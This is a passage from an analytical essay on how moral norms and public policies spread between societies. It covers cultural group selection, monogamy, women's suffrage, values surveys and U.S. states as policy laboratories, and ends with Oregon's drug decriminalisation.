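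Real cases usually mix these causes. One way to tell imitation from competition is to check whether outsiders could see the practice. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with gangs, the local groups of lobster fishermen. Radio can spread by imitation because neighbours can see the aerials on a gang's boats. A good bookkeeping system is hidden from them, so it might spread only because gangs without one tend to fail. Moral practices also differ in how visible they are. Foreigners can read a country's marriage law, but few can see what goes on inside its marriages.

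A society can also copy what its neighbours say without copying what they do. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a critical review of the field, explains that they probably borrowed the stated preference from neighbours of higher status. A survey of values would have shown the two peoples converging, although the Mukogodo were still treating their children in their own way.

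When communities copy a practice from one another, their decisions are not independent evidence that the practice is good, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem. If a hundred countries adopt a law because Britain has it, their adoption adds almost no evidence that the law is good. Their later experience with the law does add some evidence, provided they watch the results and could still repeal it.

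### Selection without understanding

Competition between groups can spread a useful rule without anyone knowing it is useful, a process called cultural group selection. Groups have different norms, which they pass on to their children and to newcomers. Norms that help a group grow, win wars, attract migrants or impress its neighbours become more common. The people who keep these norms may think they are simply obeying a god or following their ancestors.

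Selection through the death of groups is slow. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated its speed from records of small warring groups in New Guinea. For the Mae Enga, one of their strongest cases, they calculated that 18 per cent of clans died out in each 25-year generation, as Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle*.

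Suppose that in each generation 18 per cent of the clans without some useful custom die out, no clan with the custom does, and the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.82, or about 1.22, per generation. For the custom to go from one clan in ten to nine in ten, this ratio has to rise 81-fold, which takes about 22 generations, or 550 years. Clans also die out for reasons unrelated to any one custom, so the real process would take longer. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a custom that benefits groups would need 500 to 1,000 years to reach most of the groups in a region. A practice that spread around the world in a century, as votes for women did, must have spread mainly in some other way.

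Groups can also copy successful neighbours, which is faster and closer to learning. But the copiers see only that their neighbours are doing well, and have to guess which custom is responsible. Santana and colleagues (2016) point out in a commentary that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a more successful group's customs, and that group selection may not explain which ones they choose.

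Researchers disagree about how much of human culture this theory explains. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* criticizes it for having several versions that make different predictions, and finds only weak evidence that people copy whatever most of their group does, as some versions require. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* attributes to Sterelny the more basic doubt that a custom has no clear parent to inherit from, because people learn from many others and from their own surroundings.

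### The spread of monogamy

The best-developed attempt to apply the theory to a moral rule concerns marriage. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson observe in *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (2012) that about 85 per cent of the societies anthropologists have recorded allow a man several wives (polygyny). The rich and powerful men who benefit most from polygyny usually also have the most influence over the law, yet monogamy is now the legal rule in most highly developed countries.

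Henrich and colleagues start their explanation with the men who can't find a wife when other men have several. In a group of twenty men and twenty women, suppose the twelve men of highest status each marry. The top five then take a second wife, the top two a third and the top man a fourth. Seven of the twelve husbands still have only one wife, but all the women are married and eight men, 40 per cent, are left unmarried. Henrich and colleagues argue that such men take more risks and commit more crimes, so limiting each man to one wife would make a society safer and richer, and other societies would lose ground to it or copy it.

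There is good evidence for a link between unmarried men and crime. A study that followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school up to the age of 70 found that the same man was 35 per cent less likely to commit a crime while he was married. China's one-child policy provided a natural experiment, a difference between places or times that researchers can use for comparison although nobody arranged it for research. Provinces introduced the policy in different years, for reasons unrelated to crime, and it raised the number of men per woman. A rise of 0.01 in that ratio went with about 3 per cent more property and violent crime.

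The earlier link from polygyny to unmarried men now looks doubtful. Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025), in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, use a demographic model to show that a society can often have some polygyny without leaving any man single. The example of twenty men assumes equal numbers of men and women. But men tend to marry younger women, and in a growing population the younger generation is larger, so possible wives can outnumber possible husbands. Gaddy and colleagues also examined more than 84 million individual census records from 30 countries. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Does polygyny really exclude vast swaths of men from marriage* (2025), in nearly half of the censuses, areas with more polygyny had fewer unmarried men, and in under a tenth they had more.

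Gaddy and colleagues suspect that places with more polygyny also put more pressure on everyone to marry. Henrich and colleagues could reply that the same pressure might leave even fewer men single if each could have only one wife. But their theory still loses the simple pattern it relied on, and they had themselves warned against placing much confidence in their comparison of countries.

Shared circumstances might also explain part of the change. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* uses data from 29 populations to argue that as farming societies became more unequal, fewer men could afford a second wife, while very rich men gained less and less from each extra one. Monogamy would then become usual without any competition between groups. This argument explains why most people are monogamous better than it explains why a law would forbid polygyny to the few who could afford it. *Disease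 dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy* uses a computer simulation to suggest that sexually transmitted infections in larger settlements gave people a reason to punish polygyny.

It is easier to see how the laws themselves spread. Henrich and colleagues say that other societies were trying to emulate the West, and they date the bans from 1880 in Japan to 1963 in Nepal. In Utah, the Mormon church gave up plural marriage in 1890 after decades of legal, financial and military pressure from the federal government. These cases fit the patterns of prestige and force. A government could borrow European marriage law along with European railways without knowing anything about single men and crime. If the theory is correct, such a government adopted a rule with good effects without having learned that the effects were good.

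### Does success track moral worth?

Even if the theory about monogamy is right, competition between groups may not lead to better morals. Henrich and colleagues themselves expect competition to favour monogamy only among complex societies with commerce, skilled trades and standing armies. Where groups live by raiding one another for land, slaves and concubines, a large pool of restless single men is an advantage, and competition may favour more polygyny. Which practice wins therefore depends partly on how profitable raiding is, and that has no bearing on how a society ought to treat women.

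*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* calls the evidence irrefutable that larger and better organised groups have displaced others, and includes the colonisation of the Americas among its examples. The colonists' victory reflects their weapons, numbers and organisation, but it does not justify how they treated the people already there. Fierce competition also does not always produce large, complex societies. Among the Mae Enga of New Guinea, about 35 per cent of men died in war, and farming on the island is almost as old as in the Middle East, but Turchin notes that no such societies arose there.

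Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) tries to argue from cultural competition to moral progress without making this mistake. Kitcher supposes that early humans lived in small bands and cared about one another, but not reliably enough to prevent constant conflict. They agreed on rules to make up for these failures of altruism. Different bands tried different rules, which Kitcher calls "experiments of living", a phrase he takes from Mill, and present-day moralities descend from the ones that did well. *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier 2022) summarises Kitcher's view as the claim that morality is a set of rules that serve social order, and that it makes progress when the rules serve this function better.

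A caste system can keep order for centuries, so this definition seems too broad. Kitcher can answer that morality's function was to remedy failures of altruism, and that a society which ignores the wishes of its lowest caste is failing at that, however stable or powerful it becomes. This is a good answer, but it means he now judges a code by whether people respond to one another's needs, and winning is at most a rough sign of that. Someone may also ask why morality should keep its original function when people have put many other old tools to new uses, and answering them would take a further argument. Albersmeier describes Kitcher's account as an explanation of how moral progress could have come about, which is a more modest aim than showing that it did come about this way.

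Sauer (2023) is more optimistic. In *Moral Teleology*, he argues that the way societies pass institutions from one generation to the next favours moral improvement. For example, as societies grow, they share the benefits of cooperation with more people and on fairer terms, and discrimination tends to decline. He locates moral progress in institutions rather than in individual minds, so on his view a society can improve without anyone in it learning anything. That seems possible, and monogamy may be an example. But people who don't understand why a rule is good won't know when changed conditions have made it bad.

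Migration probably provides more moral information than other forms of competition between societies, because migrants have lived in the society they leave and usually know something about the one they join. But they may move for wages and merely tolerate the rules. Their choice is also weak evidence of how the successful society affects outsiders.

### Votes for women

Women's suffrage spread recently enough, and is well enough documented, for historians to separate some of these causes. It began with isolated trials, including one in Wyoming Territory, where the legislature gave women the vote in 1869. Some members believed in equal rights, and others wanted publicity that would attract women to a place where men heavily outnumbered them. Utah followed in 1870. Some politicians in the East had hoped that Utah's women would vote against polygamy, but they did not, and in 1887 Congress took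 away their vote in a law directed against the Mormon church. The trial had shown that women would vote as they saw fit, which supporters of suffrage saw as an argument for it and Congress found disappointing.

In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Australia followed in 1902, though it excluded most Aboriginal people. In 1910 the Australian Senate passed a resolution recommending votes for women to other countries. The senators declared that the reform had done nothing but good, though opponents had predicted disaster. Australia had run the experiment, and the Senate was reporting the results and comparing them with earlier predictions, as we would expect if countries were learning from one another. But the senators were not neutral judges, since women had helped to elect them.

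Many governments also ran trials at home. The political scientist Teele (2020) notes that they often let women vote in local elections first, or enfranchised only wealthy women. She says politicians may have wanted to see how women would vote, or may have been making a small concession to avoid a larger one. The decision to go further should have depended on what happened in the local elections if they were learning, and on how strong the demand for suffrage became if they were conceding.

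To compare causes across countries, researchers use event history analysis. For each year, they take the countries that have not yet adopted a practice and ask which characteristics make them more likely to adopt it that year. Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, did this for women's suffrage in 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. They found that national political conditions mattered less as the twentieth century went on, and international links and influences mattered more. By the end, votes for women had become a "taken-for-granted feature of national citizenship". A new state that wrote women's suffrage into its first constitution in 1960 was mostly adopting the standard model of what a state is.

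Most of the evidence that anyone was responding to local reasons therefore comes from the early adopters, and the many later ones add much less than their number suggests. But international influence is not always just fashion. Paxton, Hughes and Green, in *The International Women's Movement and Women's Political Representation, 1893–2003*, studied more than 150 countries and found that growing pressure from the international women's movement helps to explain when women gained political power. The historian DuBois, in *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, adds that in the overwhelming majority of countries a women's movement had demanded the vote before the government granted it, and that these movements deliberately worked across borders. Campaigners carried arguments, news of results and the prestige of earlier adopters from country to country. A statistical measure of international links combines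 the effects of all three. Separating them would require knowing what legislators had read and heard, and whether good news from an obscure country influenced them as much as the example of a powerful one.

A lack of reversals is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Hardly any country in the twentieth century took the vote from women and left it with men, which fits the idea that the results were satisfactory. But women who can vote can also defeat a proposal to take that right away.

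Switzerland's history suggests that observing women's suffrage elsewhere was not enough to persuade men to adopt it. By 1959, Swiss men had seen women vote in other European countries for decades, yet they rejected women's suffrage in a national referendum by about two to one. They accepted it in 1971. The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden still barred women from its own elections, and in April 1990 its men voted to keep the ban. The federal court overruled them that November. These men had more than a century of evidence about women's suffrage, better evidence than Wyoming's legislators had when they adopted it. But they had no reason to give up power, and Swiss rules let them decide the question without women. In a count of communities that now let women vote, their canton looks the same as New Zealand.

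### Huemer's argument from convergence

Votes for women are part of a wider trend. Over the past few centuries, opinion in much of the world has also turned against slavery, judicial torture and wars of conquest, and in favour of democracy. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that this trend is evidence for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Albersmeier classifies his argument as an inference to the best explanation. If liberal values are objectively correct, and people can slowly overcome the biases that keep them from seeing this, we should expect societies with different starting points to move towards those values. Huemer thinks such a lasting trend across so many cultures would be surprising if morality were only a product of local culture.

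The strength of this evidence depends on the rival explanations, and the six causes supply several. Countries that became liberal were often copying rich and powerful liberal countries, or had lost a war to them. Countries may also become more liberal as they become richer and safer, even without following their neighbours' example. Huemer can reply that these causes explain how liberal values spread but not why reformers in the first countries came to hold them. That is a fair point about the reformers, but it means the evidence is no longer a worldwide convergence, only a few early movements that were in close contact with one another.

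Albersmeier reports that opponents of realism usually accept that the appearance of moral progress challenges their view, and then try to explain it without moral facts. Some say that people who call a change progress are applying non-moral standards. Kitcher's functional view offers another explanation, since tools can improve even if there is no perfect tool to discover.

Sauer denies that societies ever began from deep moral disagreement. He thinks there is strong evidence that people in all cultures and periods have shared basic values, so there is no convergence for realism to explain. This is plausible for rules such as returning favours and helping one's family. It is less plausible for the question of who may vote, because societies plainly did disagree about that. Sauer could say that these disputes were about the facts and how far shared values extend. But then societies converged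 on those matters, and that convergence still needs to be explained.

### Are values still converging?

Huemer's trend may also have weakened. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They measured how far apart the countries' average answers were on each of 40 questions. Countries moved apart on 27 of them. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94 per cent on prostitution and by 61 per cent on euthanasia. A liberal trend should be easiest to see on these questions because they concern personal freedom.

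The first surveys covered few countries, so part of this growth could come from adding more varied ones later. To check this, Jackson and Medvedev looked at 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Values in these countries grew more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change in distinctiveness after that. Their other models also suggest that divergence has slowed.

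Societies can move apart while moving in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both became more accepting, but the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30. Whenever a practice spreads from no countries to all of them, they must diverge for a time. If a share p of countries has adopted it, the standard deviation between countries is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.3 when a tenth have adopted it, 0.5 when half have, and 0.3 again when nine tenths have. A survey tracking voting laws from 1893 would have shown countries diverging for decades.

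A defender of Huemer can therefore say that liberal values were still spreading during the survey period, and the recent slowdown is consistent with this. But average support for the most divergent liberal values stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa, and some countries became less liberal, which does not fit that explanation. The share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49. Hong Kong's income per person grew about as fast as Canada's, so wealth alone does not bring countries to the same values at the same speed. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that globalisation and contact are not enough to make values converge. Forty years of data cannot show where the trend will end, but they make it unsafe to treat worldwide agreement on liberal values as a fact that needs explaining.

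The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite worry, that too little variety is left. In essays on what he calls cultural drift, he argues that the world used to contain many peasant cultures, each so poor that war, famine or disease could destroy it if its norms served it badly. Trade, travel and mass media have merged most of them into a few huge cultures, whose elites share many values. Peace and wealth now protect these cultures from the effects of their mistakes, while activists and fashion change their norms faster than before. Because variety is low and selection is weak, he expects most of these changes to be harmful. His main example is the fall in birth rates below the level needed to keep populations stable.

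The survey seems to contradict Hanson, since it found variety between countries growing. But he is comparing the present with a much longer past, and some evidence supports him on that scale. One estimate is that people spoke 12,000 to 20,000 languages before farming spread, compared with about 6,000 today. Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries have become more alike. The standardised link between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first survey to 0.35 in the latest. If the world consisted of a few regional blocs drifting apart, divergence would be growing, but there would still be far fewer separate trials than in a world of peasant villages. National averages cannot settle the question, because they hide minorities such as the Amish, whom Hanson regards as among the few groups still running a different experiment.

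The survey did not measure selection, which is separate from variety. Hanson argues that selection has weakened because cultures now rarely fail. That seems right for wars of extermination and famine, but he ignores other routes of selection, since people still migrate and governments still copy countries that do well. Even if he is right, the process that has weakened favoured norms that kept a group going, including norms for raiding and conquest. Losing it might make societies worse at surviving without making them worse at telling right from wrong. Selection by the death of groups would also take centuries to show its effects at the speed Soltis and colleagues estimated for New Guinea, and the survey covers less than two generations.

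## Do states and provinces work as policy laboratories?

States and provinces within one country should find it easier to learn from one another than separate countries do. They share newspapers, courts and official statistics, and people can usually move freely between them. American judges and politicians often give this as a reason to leave decisions to the states, and they tend to quote Justice Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*.

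### The ice case

In 1925 Oklahoma's legislature declared that making and selling ice was a public business, like supplying water or gas. Anyone entering it needed a licence from a state commission, which could refuse if existing plants met local needs. The New State Ice Company had a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City. When a man named Liebmann bought land there and began to build a rival plant without a licence, the company sued to stop him.

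The company lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Justice Sutherland wrote for the majority that selling ice was an ordinary trade, like baking or shoemaking, and that Oklahoma's law protected a monopoly at the expense of customers. He reasoned that the Constitution gave Liebmann a right to enter a lawful trade, and that Oklahoma could not take it away by calling its law an experiment.

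Brandeis thought the legislature had good reasons for the law. Most Oklahoma towns had only one supplier of ice, and the state had already regulated the business for 17 years. He was writing during the Depression, which some businessmen blamed on excessive competition. They wanted similar limits on entry in other crowded industries. Brandeis wrote that nobody knew whether this would work, and that the remedy might be worse than the disease. He wanted to let a state find out, and said that a single courageous state could do so "without risk to the rest of the country".

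Brandeis stated this condition as though federalism guaranteed it. It was nearly true of the ice business because, as he noted, ice from a distant plant could not compete with local ice, so few people outside Oklahoma would have felt the law's effects. Many other laws have larger spillovers, which are effects of one community's choice on people outside it. For example, a state that permits more air pollution sends some of it to its neighbours. The condition also leaves out people inside the state. Mill wanted members of an experiment to volunteer, but Brandeis asked only that the state's citizens choose it, even though some citizens, such as Liebmann, had chosen otherwise.

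Other states were already following Oklahoma. Arkansas passed a similar law in 1929, though its own supreme court struck down the limit on entry, and legislators introduced bills in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas. These legislators had little independent evidence that the law worked. One witness who testified that service had improved was the secretary of the ice makers' association. The majority also observed that people could now buy a machine to make ice at home. Brandeis replied that Oklahoma had at most 40,000 electric refrigerators for 2.4 million people. He was right about 1932, but within a generation refrigerators had made the question unimportant.

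The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* explains that later decisions gave legislatures broad power to regulate business, so the ruling no longer has much force, although the Court never overruled it. The dissent is much better known, and people have quoted it in disputes about medical marijuana, assisted suicide and, recently, whether states may write their own AI laws.

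### Who pays for the first trial?

Brandeis assumed that some state would be courageous enough to go first. Economists have found reasons to doubt this, mainly that states can free-ride by waiting for others to run an experiment whose results everyone can use.

Suppose a trial costs 30 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, it gives each of 50 states a policy worth 10. The state that runs the trial can expect a benefit of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it loses 28 on average. The 50 states together can expect 0.2 × 500 = 100, so they gain 70. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay 0.6 for an expected benefit of 2. Without cost sharing, no state has a financial reason to run a trial that would benefit them all.

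Free-riding can also prevent cheap trials. If the cost falls to 1.5, any state would gain by running the trial alone, but it would gain more if another state ran it. Suppose the states all decide at the same time, a single trial answers the question for all of them, and they all behave alike. Each state will run the trial with the probability that makes running it and waiting equally attractive. With two states, the chance that neither runs it is 56 per cent. With 50 states, the chance that none does rises to 75 per cent, although a success would be worth 25 times as much to the states combined.

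Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) examines politicians who want to keep their jobs. According to the summary in Wiseman and Owen's *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (2018), it argues that risk aversion and free-riding make local governments unlikely to produce much efficient innovation on their own. Clowney's *Property in Law* adds that a pioneering state bears the whole loss if a policy fails, while its rivals can copy a success and avoid the mistakes that preceded it. The benefits may also arrive after the politicians who took the risk have left office.

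Clowney's remedy is to give states copyright in their statutes so that they could charge others for using them. He points to Delaware, which has a financial stake in its corporate law and keeps improving it. But copyright covers only the wording of a law, so another state could adopt the idea in different words. A patent would protect the idea, but it might slow the spread of good laws, which policy laboratories are meant to encourage. Clowney would deal with this kind of problem by making states license their laws for a fixed fee. He also admits that there is little data on how much innovation is missing, since nobody can count the experiments that states never ran.

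Popper and Hänni argue that moral experiments are also a public good, because one person can benefit from what another has learned without leaving less for anyone else. Moral pioneers risk doing something wrong and being blamed for it, a risk that other people avoid by waiting. Popper and Hänni conclude that society should subsidise such experiments and punish pioneers relatively lightly, even for large mistakes.

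This argument is sound for policies, but moral lessons may be harder to share. If living through a choice teaches more than imagining it, as Popper and Hänni think, people who watch from another state learn only part of what the participants learn. They so have less reason to wait for somebody else's results, but each community may have to repeat some of the experiment, with its harms, before it learns the same lesson.

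### Could a central government do better?

Cai and Treisman (2007) argue in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that central governments often run local trials. A country without federalism therefore doesn't have to experiment on everybody at once, although Brandeis's remark suggests it would. A 2003 survey counted well over a hundred pilot schemes in Britain over five years, including payments to students who stayed in school. Even the Soviet leadership let Georgia test a new way of managing farms before extending it to other areas. The question is therefore whether centralized or decentralized governments have better incentives to experiment.

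Their basic model covers a country with three districts of equal size over two periods. A new policy succeeds or fails in the first period, and every district can copy a success in the second. Politicians compete for votes by promising where they will run trials. Under decentralisation each district elects its own government, while under centralisation a candidate needs to win only two of the three districts.

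Suppose a success is worth 10 in each period, the chance of success is 20 per cent, and the existing policy is worth nothing. If every district can copy a success equally well, the expected value of a single trial over the two periods is as follows.

| | If a failure costs 6 | If a failure costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| District that runs the trial | −0.8 | −5.6 |
| Each of the other two districts | +2 | +2 |
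| All three together | +3.2 | −1.6 |

Independent districts will run no trials whether a failure means a loss of 6 or of 12, because whichever district went first would expect to lose. If the loss is 6, they miss a valuable opportunity. A national candidate could promise a different trial in each of the three districts. The chance that at least one would succeed is 49 per cent, and every district could expect to gain 2.08, so this promise would defeat any alternative. If the loss is 12, the country is better off without a trial, but a national candidate who promises one trial in one district would still beat a rival who promises none, because the other two districts would gain from it.

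Cai and Treisman conclude that central governments usually run too many experiments and decentralised ones too few. They also expect independent districts to all try the same, most promising policy, whereas a central government would try several. Their model assumes that central and local politicians are equally well informed and good at carrying out a policy. If local officials know their districts better, decentralisation looks better than it does in the model.

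*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) focuses more on which policies states choose to try. It models two districts that have different tastes, for instance about how much a health reform should redistribute, but that both value a policy that works well. If the districts could coordinate, they would try policies close enough to each other's tastes that both could use a success. Without coordination, they try policies that are further apart, so a success in one district is less useful to the other.

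Suppose, for example, that a trial costs 0.4 and has an even chance of success, and a success is worth 1. A district with no neighbours would run it. But if a neighbour with the same tastes is already running a trial, a second one is useful only if it succeeds and the first fails, which happens a quarter of the time. The second trial is therefore worth 0.25 to each district, so neither will run it, even though its combined value of 0.5 exceeds its cost. Now suppose that the neighbour's policy suits the second district so badly that copying it would lose more than 0.6 of its value. The second district will then run its own trial, and the first may learn something from it. So a district can benefit from choosing a policy that its neighbour will not want to copy. Callander and Harstad find that districts will even move away from the policy they like best to discourage copying.

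Callander and Harstad's solution is for the central government to let the districts experiment first and later impose one policy on all of them. Each district then has a reason to experiment, so that its own policy will be the one imposed, and may choose something more acceptable to its neighbour. Callander gave Andrews (2015) a similar example, the Massachusetts health reform, parts of which Congress later used in the Affordable Care Act. Callander and Harstad attribute the benefit to the competition beforehand, and accept that imposing one policy is inefficient in itself because some districts may have to give up a policy that suits them better.

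These economists all think independent states will experiment badly, but they disagree about the remedy. Cai and Treisman think a central government can run the trials itself, though it may sacrifice a region whose votes it does not need. Callander and Harstad want the central government to hold back until the states have experimented. They also think differences between states can help, because a state that cannot easily use its neighbour's policy has less reason to wait for the neighbour to experiment.

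In all of these models, people agree about what counts as success. Callander and Harstad come closest to allowing disagreement, because they separate a policy's quality from how well it suits local tastes, but everyone in their model still recognises quality the same way. That assumption is reasonable for a tax system that loses less money to fraud. If states tried different laws on assisted suicide, they would disagree about how to choose the winner, and a government that imposed one law would also end the experiment for everyone who thought it had chosen wrongly.

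### What do American states copy?

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, including voter registration by mail and the monitoring of prescription drugs. They used event history analysis, as Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan had for women's suffrage. They tested whether a state was more likely to adopt a policy when unusually many of its nearest neighbours had already adopted it. They ran the same test for states with similar populations and economies, states that voted similarly, and states under the same party's control.

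The measure of nearness is based on the closest third of the other states. If 16 states have adopted a policy and five of them are among a state's 15 nearest, the state scores close to 0, because that is about the number expected by chance. If ten of the 16 are among its nearest, it scores almost 1. The other measures work similarly, so their effects can be compared.

From the 1950s to the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was its nearness to states that had already adopted it. Nearness has remained about as useful a predictor since 2000, but party alignment is now a better one. In the most recent decade, a state had roughly a 5 per cent chance of adopting a given policy in a given year. DellaVigna and Kim estimate that raising a state's nearness score from 0 to 1 would increase this chance to about 7 per cent. Raising its party-control score by the same amount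 would increase the chance to about 9 per cent if one party held the governorship and both houses of the legislature.

States also adopt policies faster than they did in the early decades, when the yearly chance of adoption was about 3 per cent. But the share of laws that reach more than 20 states within ten years has not grown. More laws now reach between 11 and 20 states in that time, as one would expect if many spread quickly among one party's states and then stop.

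DellaVigna and Kim tested whether party control matters only because voters in Republican and Democratic states want different things. When they added survey data on voters' policy opinions and data on migration between states, the effect of similar voting fell by about a third, but the effect of party control hardly changed. When one party gained full control of a state after 1990, the state's government became about two percentage points more likely to adopt policies on that party's side than policies on the other side. They found no such effect before 1990. This is good evidence that parties now influence which laws spread, even after accounting for what voters want.

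States' decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, have come to follow party lines more closely. When the programme began in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and a state's politics did not predict how soon it would join. Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government later offered to pay the full cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016, and 90 per cent after that. Republican states were much slower to accept, although a larger share of their people would have benefited.

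A Republican could answer that these states were not ignoring the evidence, since someone can understand what public insurance does and still object to expanding it. This is a fair objection to using the number of eligible people to measure what a state ought to want. But in Idaho, Utah, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Missouri and South Dakota, which usually vote Republican, voters approved the expansion by ballot after their legislatures had declined to adopt it. In those states at least, the delay seems to have come more from politicians than from the values of the majority.

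DellaVigna and Kim lacked data on how well most of the policies worked, so they cannot say how much results matter in general. They could classify some policies from economics papers as effective or ineffective, and party politics had become more important for both kinds. This is weak evidence against learning, because researchers often publish their results after many states have decided. The earlier importance of nearness does not prove that states were learning either, since neighbours may also have faced similar problems or competed for the same businesses.

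A state can even have good reason to learn mainly from states governed by the same party. A state that wants to reduce the number of abortions will find little to imitate in one that wants to make them easier to obtain. But the second state's results could still show the first how its own law harms women, and it will miss this if it looks only at its allies.

### Are interest groups the real experimenters?

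States experiment more than the free-riding problem would suggest. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that networks of interest groups, activists and funders do most of the work of thinking of policies, drafting laws and giving politicians reasons to support them. They see these networks as the real laboratories of democracy, and state officials as more like the networks' test subjects.

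Republicans gained full control of Iowa's government in the 2016 elections and soon passed a law that weakened public-sector unions. The bill drew heavily on a proposal by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation that writes model laws for states. An affiliate of a national association of think tanks published papers supporting the bill, and the Iowa branch of another national group pressed legislators to support it.

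This helps explain why free-riding does not stop experiments. A national network wants its policy to succeed everywhere, so in the example of the 50 states it would weigh the cost of 30 against the expected benefit of 100, if its members valued the policy as much as the states did. The explanation also fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding about parties, although they say they cannot yet separate the influence of lobbyists, party rules and organisations that supply ready-made laws.

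The networks both help and hinder learning. If a dozen states pass the same bill, researchers can measure its effects more reliably than they could in one state. But those states are testing only one idea, just as nearly all the Paris workshops began with equal pay. A group that exists to promote a policy also has little reason to publicise the policy's failures. Tyler and Gerken want courts to set fair rules for competition between networks instead of protecting states from the federal government. This would help if opposing networks examined each other's results, but they have as much reason to exaggerate failures as to report them accurately.

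### When results matter

Some governments do respond to evidence. Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program in 1997 to help states insure children in low-income families, and states could design their own programmes within federal limits. In a 2006 paper, the political scientist Craig Volden compared pairs of states and found that a state was more likely to copy another that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance. Callander and Harstad cite his work as evidence that successes spread between similar states.

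This is close to how a policy laboratory is supposed to work, but the case was unusually favourable to learning. Almost everyone agreed that fewer children should go without insurance, and official statistics showed which states were achieving this. States have no comparable statistic for whether their divorce laws are fair.

Volden could not rule out that states that copied successful programmes differed in some other way. The economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues avoided this problem in experiments with Brazilian mayors and other local officials, published in 2021. In one, they told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. In another, officials were willing to pay to learn the results of research, and they gave more weight to larger studies.

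Hjort and colleagues chose the mayors at random, so their experiment is the strongest evidence here that results can cause a government to adopt a policy. It also suggests that some governments fail to learn simply because nobody tells them what others have found. But reminder letters are cheap and few voters have strong feelings about them, so mayors might respond differently to evidence against a policy their party had promised.

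### Policy trials in China

Evidence from policy trials is more useful when the trials are well designed. Wiseman and Owen describe the different laws of American states as a "haphazard patchwork" and think federal agencies have often run better experiments. After the dust storms of the 1930s, for example, federal researchers tested ways to protect soil and demonstrated the best ones to farmers. A central government can choose what to test, collect the same data everywhere and publish the results.

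China has used local trials on a very large scale. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) examined the country's policy experiments since 1980. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, they collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 experiments started by 98 central ministries and commissions. This supports Cai and Treisman's point that a country can experiment locally without a federal system.

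But the trials often gave the government misleading information. The working-paper version of *Policy Experimentation in China* reports that more than 80 per cent of the experiments were run disproportionately in richer places. Suppose half of a country's counties are rich, and a policy raises incomes by 6 per cent in rich counties but has no effect in poor ones. If three quarters of the test sites are rich, the average gain will be 4.5 per cent in the trial but only 3 per cent across the country. Mill saw the same weakness in testing socialism in villages of volunteers.

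Local politicians also put extra effort into the experiments, which they did not repeat when the policy became national, so the results partly reflected how hard ambitious officials could work while their superiors were watching. Wang and Yang find that the government did not fully allow for either problem when it interpreted the results. This should worry supporters of Callander and Harstad's tournament, because competition can give states a reason not only to experiment but also to make their own experiments look better than they are.

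A government could reduce both problems by choosing test sites at random and checking results again as a policy spreads. Ending local experiments would not be an improvement. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses millions of Chinese policy documents from 2004 to 2020 to study how policies begin and spread. It concludes that greater central control after 2013 made local governments adapt policies less to their own conditions, often at an economic cost.

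### Oregon's drug law

In November 2020, about 58 per cent of Oregon's voters approved Measure 110, which ended criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs such as heroin and methamphetamine. From February 2021, people caught with them faced a $100 fine, which they could avoid by calling a hotline for a health screening. The measure also set aside money from cannabis taxes for treatment and other services. Supporters often pointed to Portugal, which had decriminalised possession in 2001 while expanding treatment. Oregon ended penalties much faster than it expanded treatment. Much of the new money took more than a year to reach treatment providers, and few people who received fines called the hotline.

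Overdose deaths rose sharply, and many residents complained about public drug use. In 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again, with support from both parties. The reversal was partial, because the state continued to fund treatment and encouraged counties to offer it as an alternative to prosecution. This can be seen as a policy laboratory at work, in which a state tried something new, saw that it failed and changed course.

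Fentanyl's arrival makes the result much harder to interpret. This synthetic opioid is far stronger than heroin, and it spread through drug markets in the eastern United States several years before it became common in the West. It was taking over Oregon's market around the time Measure 110 took effect. Anyone who only compares deaths before and after the measure will therefore blame the measure for some deaths that fentanyl caused.

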